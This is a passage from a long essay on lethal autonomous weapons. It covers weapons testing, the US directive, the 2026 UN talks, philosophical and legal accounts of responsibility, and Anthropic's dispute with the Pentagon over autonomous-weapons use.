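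This arrangement is reasonable, but a test that lets through one bad version in 20 will eventually let one through if the army uses it every three weeks. The army should therefore require stronger evidence for each update than it would for a single review, or update the munition less often.

A weapon that changes its own weights during use cannot meet even this requirement. If 500 munitions learned separately, they would soon be 500 different weapons, none of them tested in its current form. Reviewers could approve such a weapon only if separate, fixed software limited its attacks so tightly that the learning could not affect whether they were lawful.

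In September 2026 Türkiye also put on record its understanding that nothing in the expert group's report required states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. A ministry that buys the munition without its training images can still run its own trials, but it cannot tell whether its test images resemble those the recogniser learned from, so it cannot know whether the trials were too easy.

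### The American directive

The best-known national policy on these weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revision was still in force in spring 2026. The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible so that its meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare. The requirement does not necessarily mean that somebody must control the weapon by hand.

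The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic surroundings against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. If learning or anything else changes how the system operates, the department must test it again. In addition to the usual legal review, the munition would need senior officials' approval before formal development began and again before it reached the troops.

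These requirements cover much of what the worked review calls for. The closest they come to requiring an explanation is requiring training that lets users understand how the weapon's autonomy works and where its limits are. But an operator could learn from this training that the munition is unreliable on wet roads without learning why.

The protection has weaknesses. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need, when a department is most likely to accept a poorly tested weapon. The department can also rewrite its own directive, although Congress requires it to give notice of any change within 30 days. Congress also requires the department to report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and a later law requires it to notify Congress of waivers.

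### Whether existing law is enough

Russia said in September 2026 that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. The United States also opposes new legal standards. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US view that "human control" is a new term, that humanitarian law contains no such requirement, and that states understand the term differently. The United States would rather spell out the existing rules in detail and agree on measures that help armies follow them.

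The worked review gives this side considerable support, because the existing rules were enough to reject the munition for use in the town without any new rule about autonomy. A weapon that hits civilians more often than tanks is unlawful whether a person, a recogniser or a faulty fuse causes the error. The American complaint about vague terms is also fair, since it has proved hard to say what meaningful human control requires.

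But the existing rules let each state decide privately how much foresight is enough. A government could approve the munition by assuming a lower error rate for the town or by defining the launch as the attack. Outsiders would probably learn of this only after people had died. Austria made a similar point in September, when it called for legal clarity and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Some states think existing rules already imply human control. In another United Nations transcript of the talks, one delegation argued that distinction, proportionality and care in attack require a great deal of human control and reasoning. On that view, a new treaty would make an existing requirement explicit.

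Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a ban on those that target people, and strict limits on all others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a rule against using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. The rule would allow the munition to be used in the desert but not in the town. It largely repeats the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it would force states to address directly whether users can foresee a weapon's effects.

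The proposed ban on targeting people goes beyond existing law. It would cover both developing and using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target descriptions represent people. The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt the weapons, though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

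The argument about surrender is the most relevant to opacity. A tank looks much the same from one hour to the next, but a soldier stops being a lawful target the moment he is too badly wounded to fight or clearly surrenders. A recogniser would have to detect this change in people who may be lying in mud or holding up a rifle to throw it away. The argument is less convincing in places where no civilian can enter and soldiers can reliably signal surrender, but such places are rare.

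The ban would probably not apply to the munition that seeks out armoured vehicles, even though it kills their crews, because its target description specifies a vehicle. The treaty against anti-personnel mines similarly does not cover mines designed to be set off only by vehicles. A manufacturer could exploit this by describing a weapon that seeks out motorcycles as one that targets vehicles.

Another ICRC proposal would deal with the motorcycle by restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Under the Protocol, a civilian object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so even a perfect recogniser could not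 tell that its use had changed. The restriction seems the most useful of the new rules because it would spare developers a task that no amount of image training could accomplish. Some difficulties would remain, since an armoured ambulance can look like other armoured vehicles and destroying a burnt-out tank may offer no military advantage.

### The elements agreed in 2026

The group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the elements to the other states the following week. As the United Nations transcript records, they include:

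- a description of the weapons concerned;
- an affirmation that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human control and judgment, with details of how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

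The chair had explained before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A company therefore could not exclude the munition from the description by selling it as a remotely piloted drone if its software also had a mode for selecting targets by itself.

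Of the measures in the chair's summary, those on risk come closest to addressing opacity. Like the older rules, they concern a weapon's effects rather than its inner workings. The July draft was more detailed. According to the ICRC, it required testing in realistic and varied surroundings, and its paragraph 39 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch reported that the references to all four were removed from the final text. Paragraph 32 of the draft prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye still listed a paragraph with that number among those containing the word "must".

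Explainability matters less to the legality of an attack than predictability and reliability, because existing law depends on foresight. An explicit predictability requirement could help reviewers decide how much foresight to demand. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement the campaign group made in March, asked for the deletion of a phrase that set such measures apart from states' legal obligations, because the group wanted the measures to become binding. Austria said in September that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations.

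The report recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

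Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the UN Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. States that want one sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as they did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. Opponents could not veto such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that join. Russia and the United States stayed out of the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one, so their weapons would still be subject only to their own reviews.

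## Assigning responsibility before and after a failure

Even a munition that passes its weapons review can kill the wrong person. In the desert review, the chance of a wrong attack was about 1 in 5,000 searches, so an army that makes 5,000 searches should expect one. Suppose this attack kills a civilian lorry driver even though the company, the ministry and the commander all followed their procedures. Some philosophers think that it would be unfair to blame anyone for his death, and that this is reason enough not to build the weapon.

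### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, and that they control it only if they can predict what it will do. The manufacturers and operators of machines that learn cannot predict this. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

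Matthias's argument best fits a machine that keeps changing its own rules while it operates. The munition's weights are frozen, and knowing its measured error rate gives the engineers some of the control he thought manufacturers would lose.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and ruled out the three obvious candidates for blame. The programmer may have warned buyers that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. Also, the more independently a machine acts, the less its behaviour follows from the programmer's work. Sparrow compares programmers with parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it is also unfair to blame the commander, whose order to launch did not determine which target the machine would attack. Finally, he argues that blaming the machine makes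 no sense because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

Sparrow also compares these weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to bear all the blame but are too immature to bear it themselves. In his debate with Forge, Galliott replies that Sparrow overstates the responsibility gap. He thinks Sparrow misunderstands the limits of machine learning and overlooks how much people contribute to even the most autonomous systems.

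This criticism is fair when applied to the munition. According to Schieman's *The Soldier's Share*, Sparrow was thinking of future machines with internal states roughly like beliefs, values and perhaps desires. Such a machine might decide to attack in the commander's place, as a soldier who disobeys orders does. The munition only scores images and dives on whatever scores high enough. Sparrow's point about the programmer's warning also works against him, because a warning that passes the risk to the buyers makes them responsible and so leaves no responsibility gap.

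### Answering for the decision to release the weapon

The philosopher Miller (2025) doubts that unpredictability creates a moral gap. He argues that politicians or commanders who deploy a weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its results would be unpredictable and possibly deadly. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In one of his examples, which resembles the attack on the lorry, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and no person can step in. He adds that when even the designers do not understand how a system works, people should follow the precautionary principle and err on the side of safety.

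Like Leveringhaus, Miller (2025) holds people responsible for knowingly imposing the risk, even though nobody chose the lorry. He treats this responsibility as joint because many people contribute to an attack. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, he gives the example of a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are jointly responsible for the killing, and each is also responsible for their own task. Armies can assign such responsibilities to particular posts in advance, and can discipline or prosecute people who fail in them. For the munition, an engineer could sign for the error rate and the tested conditions, an official for the accuracy of the manual, and the commander for the search box and the information about civilians.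 If the driver died because the manual left out wet roads, investigators would know to question the official first.

Signatures help less when a death results from several small misunderstandings. For example, the engineers might test the munition "in daylight", the official might take this to include dusk, and the commander might launch it at half past four on a winter afternoon. Joint responsibility helps here because it gives each of them a duty to check with the others.

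Schieman reaches a similar conclusion from military practice. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so they always share responsibility with the people who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted Green despite several criminal convictions. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a form for the combat stress team he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Schieman does not think this lessens Green's guilt, but he also blames Green's superiors for keeping him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not limit his killing to lawful targets. Because a weapon cannot share the blame, all of it falls on people.

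The comparison is strongest when there was a warning, as with the Patriot, whose tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft, and weaker when every test went well. But Schieman holds that a commander's competence matters morally as well as her knowledge and intentions, so she cannot excuse herself by saying she never understood the weapon. He expects new weapons to increase these burdens of foresight and competence. He is less afraid of a world in which nobody is accountable than of one in which many people share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on their behalf.

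These replies may close the responsibility gap, but they do little to show that such weapons can be developed responsibly. Someone who has to answer for a death may still have acted irresponsibly. If the engineers are to blame for the driver's death because they released a weapon they knew to be unpredictable, then they were wrong to release it, and wrong to develop it for release. Miller himself would prohibit weapons that operate without any human supervision, mainly because only people can understand and apply moral principles, though he would accept some weapons that a supervisor can stop.

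### Failures within an accepted limit

On Miller's reply, the developers are to blame only if the risk they took was unjustified. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), consider what follows if it was justified. Engineers build most things to a tolerance, a rate of failure accepted beforehand. A town might build a bridge to withstand every flood except the kind that comes once in a thousand years. If such a flood destroys the bridge and people die, there may be nobody to blame, provided the tolerance was reasonable and the builders met it. On this view, if the munition's makers and users kept to a justified tolerance, and the driver died in one of the failures it allows for, his death was a terrible accident. It leaves no responsibility gap, because nobody did anything that deserves blame.

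Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and they conclude that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make it. The comparison between the bridge and the munition is weakest on fairness, because the townspeople use the bridge and can vote on how strong to make it. An army that used the munition to spare its own soldiers while increasing the danger to civilians would shift risk onto people who never agreed to bear it.

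Nor can a single death show whether the weapon is within its limit. Suppose the limit is one wrong attack in 5,000 searches and the army has made 5,000. If errors are independent and the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least *k* wrong attacks is approximately

1 − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(*k* − 1)!) / *e*

where *e* is about 2.718. This gives 26 percent for two or more wrong attacks, but only 2 percent for four or more. Two would be no surprise, while four would be strong evidence that the munition is worse than its makers claimed. (Copies that share a flaw may fail in clusters, which makes the calculation less reliable, but a cluster is itself a reason to stop.) Anyone who keeps launching the munition after that knows of the problem, or should, and can no longer appeal to the limit. So the excuse is available only to an army that counts its wrong attacks.

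Responsibility is harder to assign when the developers tested honestly, set a reasonable limit and met it in every trial, but the recogniser has a flaw that no trial revealed. Suppose that in one kind of desert it attacks wrongly once in 50 searches. The driver's death then falls outside the limit, even though nobody was careless. Opacity makes such cases more likely, but drug makers sometimes face the same situation when a side effect appears only after millions of people have taken a medicine.

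Miller could reply that the developers knew there might be flaws they had not found. But every developer of an opaque weapon knows this, so that knowledge alone does not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. Their responsibility depends more on how hard they looked for flaws and how much damage they allowed one undiscovered flaw to do. A company that advised the army to inspect the results of the first 20 launches has a much better defence than one that encouraged it to launch 500 at once.

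### What the law can do

Criminal courts require more than moral blame. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. For most crimes the statute requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted less. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. For the commander who launched the munition, the result depends on what was in her mind:

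| What the commander knew or wanted | Is the death a war crime? |
|---|---|
| She wanted the munition to hit civilians | Yes |
| She knew it was practically certain to hit some | Probably |
| She knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Possibly under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, probably not under the International Criminal Court's |
| She should have known of the risk but did not | No, though national military law may punish negligence |
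| She could not have known | No |

The driver's death in the desert belongs near the bottom of the table, since the commander knew only of a tiny risk that the review had approved. A launch over the town would belong higher up, because anyone who had read the test results would expect the munition to attack more civilian vehicles than tanks. Prosecutors would not have to prove that she knew which vehicle it would hit, since the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić for the rocket attacks on Zagreb although nobody could have said where each rocket would land. Prosecutors would have to prove that she knew how likely the munition was to attack civilian vehicles, which is difficult if the company gave her only an average error rate. Engineers are even harder to convict, because they usually finish their work long before the attack and prosecutors would have to prove that they knowingly helped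 someone else commit a crime.

Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine might suit opaque weapons because "should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The munition is not a subordinate, and it cannot commit a crime because, as Miller points out, a machine has no intentions. A commander could be liable for failing to stop soldiers who launched it over a town in order to kill civilians, but not if they launched it over the desert in good faith, because they would have committed no crime. Schieman can avoid this obstacle where he uses command responsibility as a moral idea. States could also remove the obstacle in their own military law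 by making it an offence for a commander to launch a weapon that she should have known was unfit for the place.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. It is still responsible if software selected the target, since its soldiers launched the weapon. But there must have been a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution, the attack on the lorry may have broken no rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target counts as a violation.

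Even when a state has broken the law, the claim normally belongs to the victim's government, not the family. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected claims from relatives of Afghan civilians killed in a 2009 air strike that a German officer ordered near Kunduz.

Families cannot easily sue the manufacturer either, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects on three conditions: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives companies that make opaque weapons a reason to test less, because they then have fewer dangers to disclose. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the victims sued the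 US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims that arise from combat.

Governments can still pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's Iranian victims. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) includes a chapter by the lawyer Diego Mauri on state liability for autonomous weapons, titled "Killer Pays", which echoes the environmental principle that the polluter pays. A scheme on these lines could compensate every victim of a wrong attack, even if no one was at fault.

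Suppose it paid $1 million for each wrong attack. In the desert, the expected cost would be

$1,000,000 × 1/5,000 = $200

per search. Over the town, where about two attacks in three would hit a civilian vehicle, it would be roughly $680,000 for each munition. A ministry would hardly notice the first amount, but the second would give it a strong financial reason to keep the munition out of towns. A rich state might pay anyway, and money does not make a reckless attack acceptable. But compensation is the one legal remedy that can reach the driver's family even if nobody did anything wrong.

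### Responsibility that nobody enforces

An army could ask a volunteer to accept responsibility for a weapon beforehand, as in Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, instead of looking for someone to blame after a failure. In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) imagines an official called Jay who accepted responsibility in this way for a weapon that went on to do serious and unpredictable damage. Chomanski does not dismiss the guilt Jay may feel. But if Jay keeps his rank and reputation, the next official has little reason to be more careful.

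Chomanski doubts that armed forces would impose any such penalty on Jay, and his main evidence is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an Islamic State attack on its troops, but admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law and left any punishment to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed.

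People chose that target, so opacity did not protect anyone from punishment. The strike also received worldwide press coverage. If nobody was punished even then, punishment seems no more likely after an error by an opaque recogniser in a remote area. Chomanski attributes the lack of punishment to incentives. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice relies largely on soldiers' own accounts of what they did, and that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial even when their own conduct may be in question.

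The lack of punishment in the Kabul case does not prove that anyone escaped punishment they deserved, since an honest mistake may deserve none. The American record is also mixed. The US military disciplined 16 people after the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, although it charged none of them with a crime. The strongest objection to the Kabul decision is that no independent body made it.

Chomanski also worries that strict enforcement would make people too cautious. In the early 1980s, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander who would be punished for the munition's mistakes but never for leaving it unused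 might instead order an artillery barrage that kills more civilians. An army could reduce this problem by judging her on how well she compared the options, whatever the outcome.

A developer who relies on such institutions has an incomplete safety case. If an army's record suggests that it will not discipline members who ignore the manual, the engineers know this or should know it, and by Miller's reasoning they share responsibility for what happens, even if they only supply the munition. They need safeguards that do not depend on the buyer's willingness to punish its own members. They could build limits into the software, require by contract that independent investigators receive the records of every wrong attack, and have the buyer pay into a compensation fund before delivery. If the buyer refuses these terms, the company has to decide whether to sell at all.

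### Whether to do the work at all

In his debate with Galliott, Forge argues that no contract could make designing weapons acceptable. He holds that harming people, or providing the means to harm them, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. He thinks building weapons can meet this standard, as when Soviet factories made T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany, but designing them cannot, because people can reproduce a design at other times and for other purposes. The Soviet Union later used T-34s to suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. Nazi killing squads in the Soviet Union carried a rifle that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898.

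Forge does not blame Mauser for those murders. He holds designers responsible for an object's primary purpose, the one they designed it for, and not for uses it happens to allow, such as putting a flower in a rifle barrel. A lorry's designer is not to blame if a terrorist drives it into a crowd, because its purpose is to carry goods. But a weapon's purpose is to kill, so its designer has provided a means of killing, no matter who uses it. Forge therefore thinks the developers of an autonomous weapon have done wrong even if nobody ever launches it.

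His point about reuse applies even more strongly to software than to tanks. Copying a recogniser's weights costs almost nothing, and a buyer with its own engineers could retrain the munition to attack buses. Developers can make the software expire unless they renew it, which Mauser could not do with a rifle, but a capable buyer may be able to bypass this restriction.

Forge's argument has a weak step, however. His principle requires good reason to believe that a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but he then objects that no designer can know that a weapon will have *only* justified uses, which is a much stricter test. The designer of a system that shoots down missiles might reasonably expect it to save far more people than it kills, even if someone eventually misuses it. Forge could answer that nobody can estimate the harm a design will do over a century. This worry is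 serious for a cheap munition that many countries could copy, but less so for a large naval gun useful mainly for defence.

Galliott agrees that designers bear some responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills innocent people, even if it malfunctions, since they knew this was possible. But he finds Forge's position too demanding and thinks that responsibility comes in degrees. In his view, people with more power and resources have a greater duty to act when problems arise, and manufacturers are in a unique position to anticipate the risks of learning systems. If they withdraw, a less reputable company may do the work, and fixing the problems afterwards will cost more. A responsible manufacturer could make a weapon abort its attack when it recognises a red cross, or program it with the locations of schools and hospitals. Galliott even suggests that designers may sometimes do wrong by refusing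 work that the public has approved.

Their deepest disagreement is about whether people have a duty to prevent harm. Forge thinks failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a designer who refuses to work on a weapon is not to blame, whoever takes her place. Those who accept such a duty still have to show that she can prevent harm by taking part. Suppose her munition would make one wrong attack in 5,000 searches and a rival's would make one in 500. Over 5,000 searches, her participation would prevent nine wrong attacks. But if the rival would need five more years to build a working munition, her refusal would prevent all the wrong attacks her munition would have made in those years. She should also be suspicious of the argument that taking part prevents harm, because every company can claim that its competitors would build something worse.

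An earlier refusal partly supports Galliott. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone video. Other companies continued the work, although this does not show that they were less careful than Google. In 2025, Google also dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Anthropic's refusal

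The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models to the department, insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

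The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply chain risk, a label for firms that might expose military systems to sabotage. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic again gave reliability as its reason for refusing autonomous weapons, saying that current models would endanger soldiers and civilians. It objected to surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. So unlike Forge, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of the limits of current AI, and better systems could remove much of the objection. Its claim was also about large general models such as Claude, so it does not show how reliable a small recogniser for armoured vehicles would be.

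The department made the designation in March under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version as "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government had argued that it was responding to the company's refusal of contract terms, not punishing its opinions. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the risk that overly restricted models would shut down during a military operation.

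Anthropic feared that a weapon using its models would attack when it should not, while the department feared that the models would stop working when soldiers needed them. The appeals court did not have to decide whether Claude was fit to control weapons. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company can therefore have good reasons for refusing and still lose its military contracts. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

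The dispute also partly tests Galliott's prediction about less careful makers. The department had other suppliers, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. But at least one other supplier, OpenAI, says it has set a similar limit. It says its contracts with the department do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the company's own description, and it does not show what limits other suppliers have set or how well any of these limits work in practice.

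Written limits on how customers may use a model do not change what the model will do when asked. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that rules Anthropic announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. It also describes a test in which the American firm Vals AI asked models from several companies to mark military targets in images. Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff, and in 69 percent of its responses to satellite photographs of an Iranian town, it marked a school beside a military compound. OpenAI's three models never marked the school. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". The results support Anthropic's claim that such models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but they also show that a company that forbids a use has to test whether its software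 will do it anyway.
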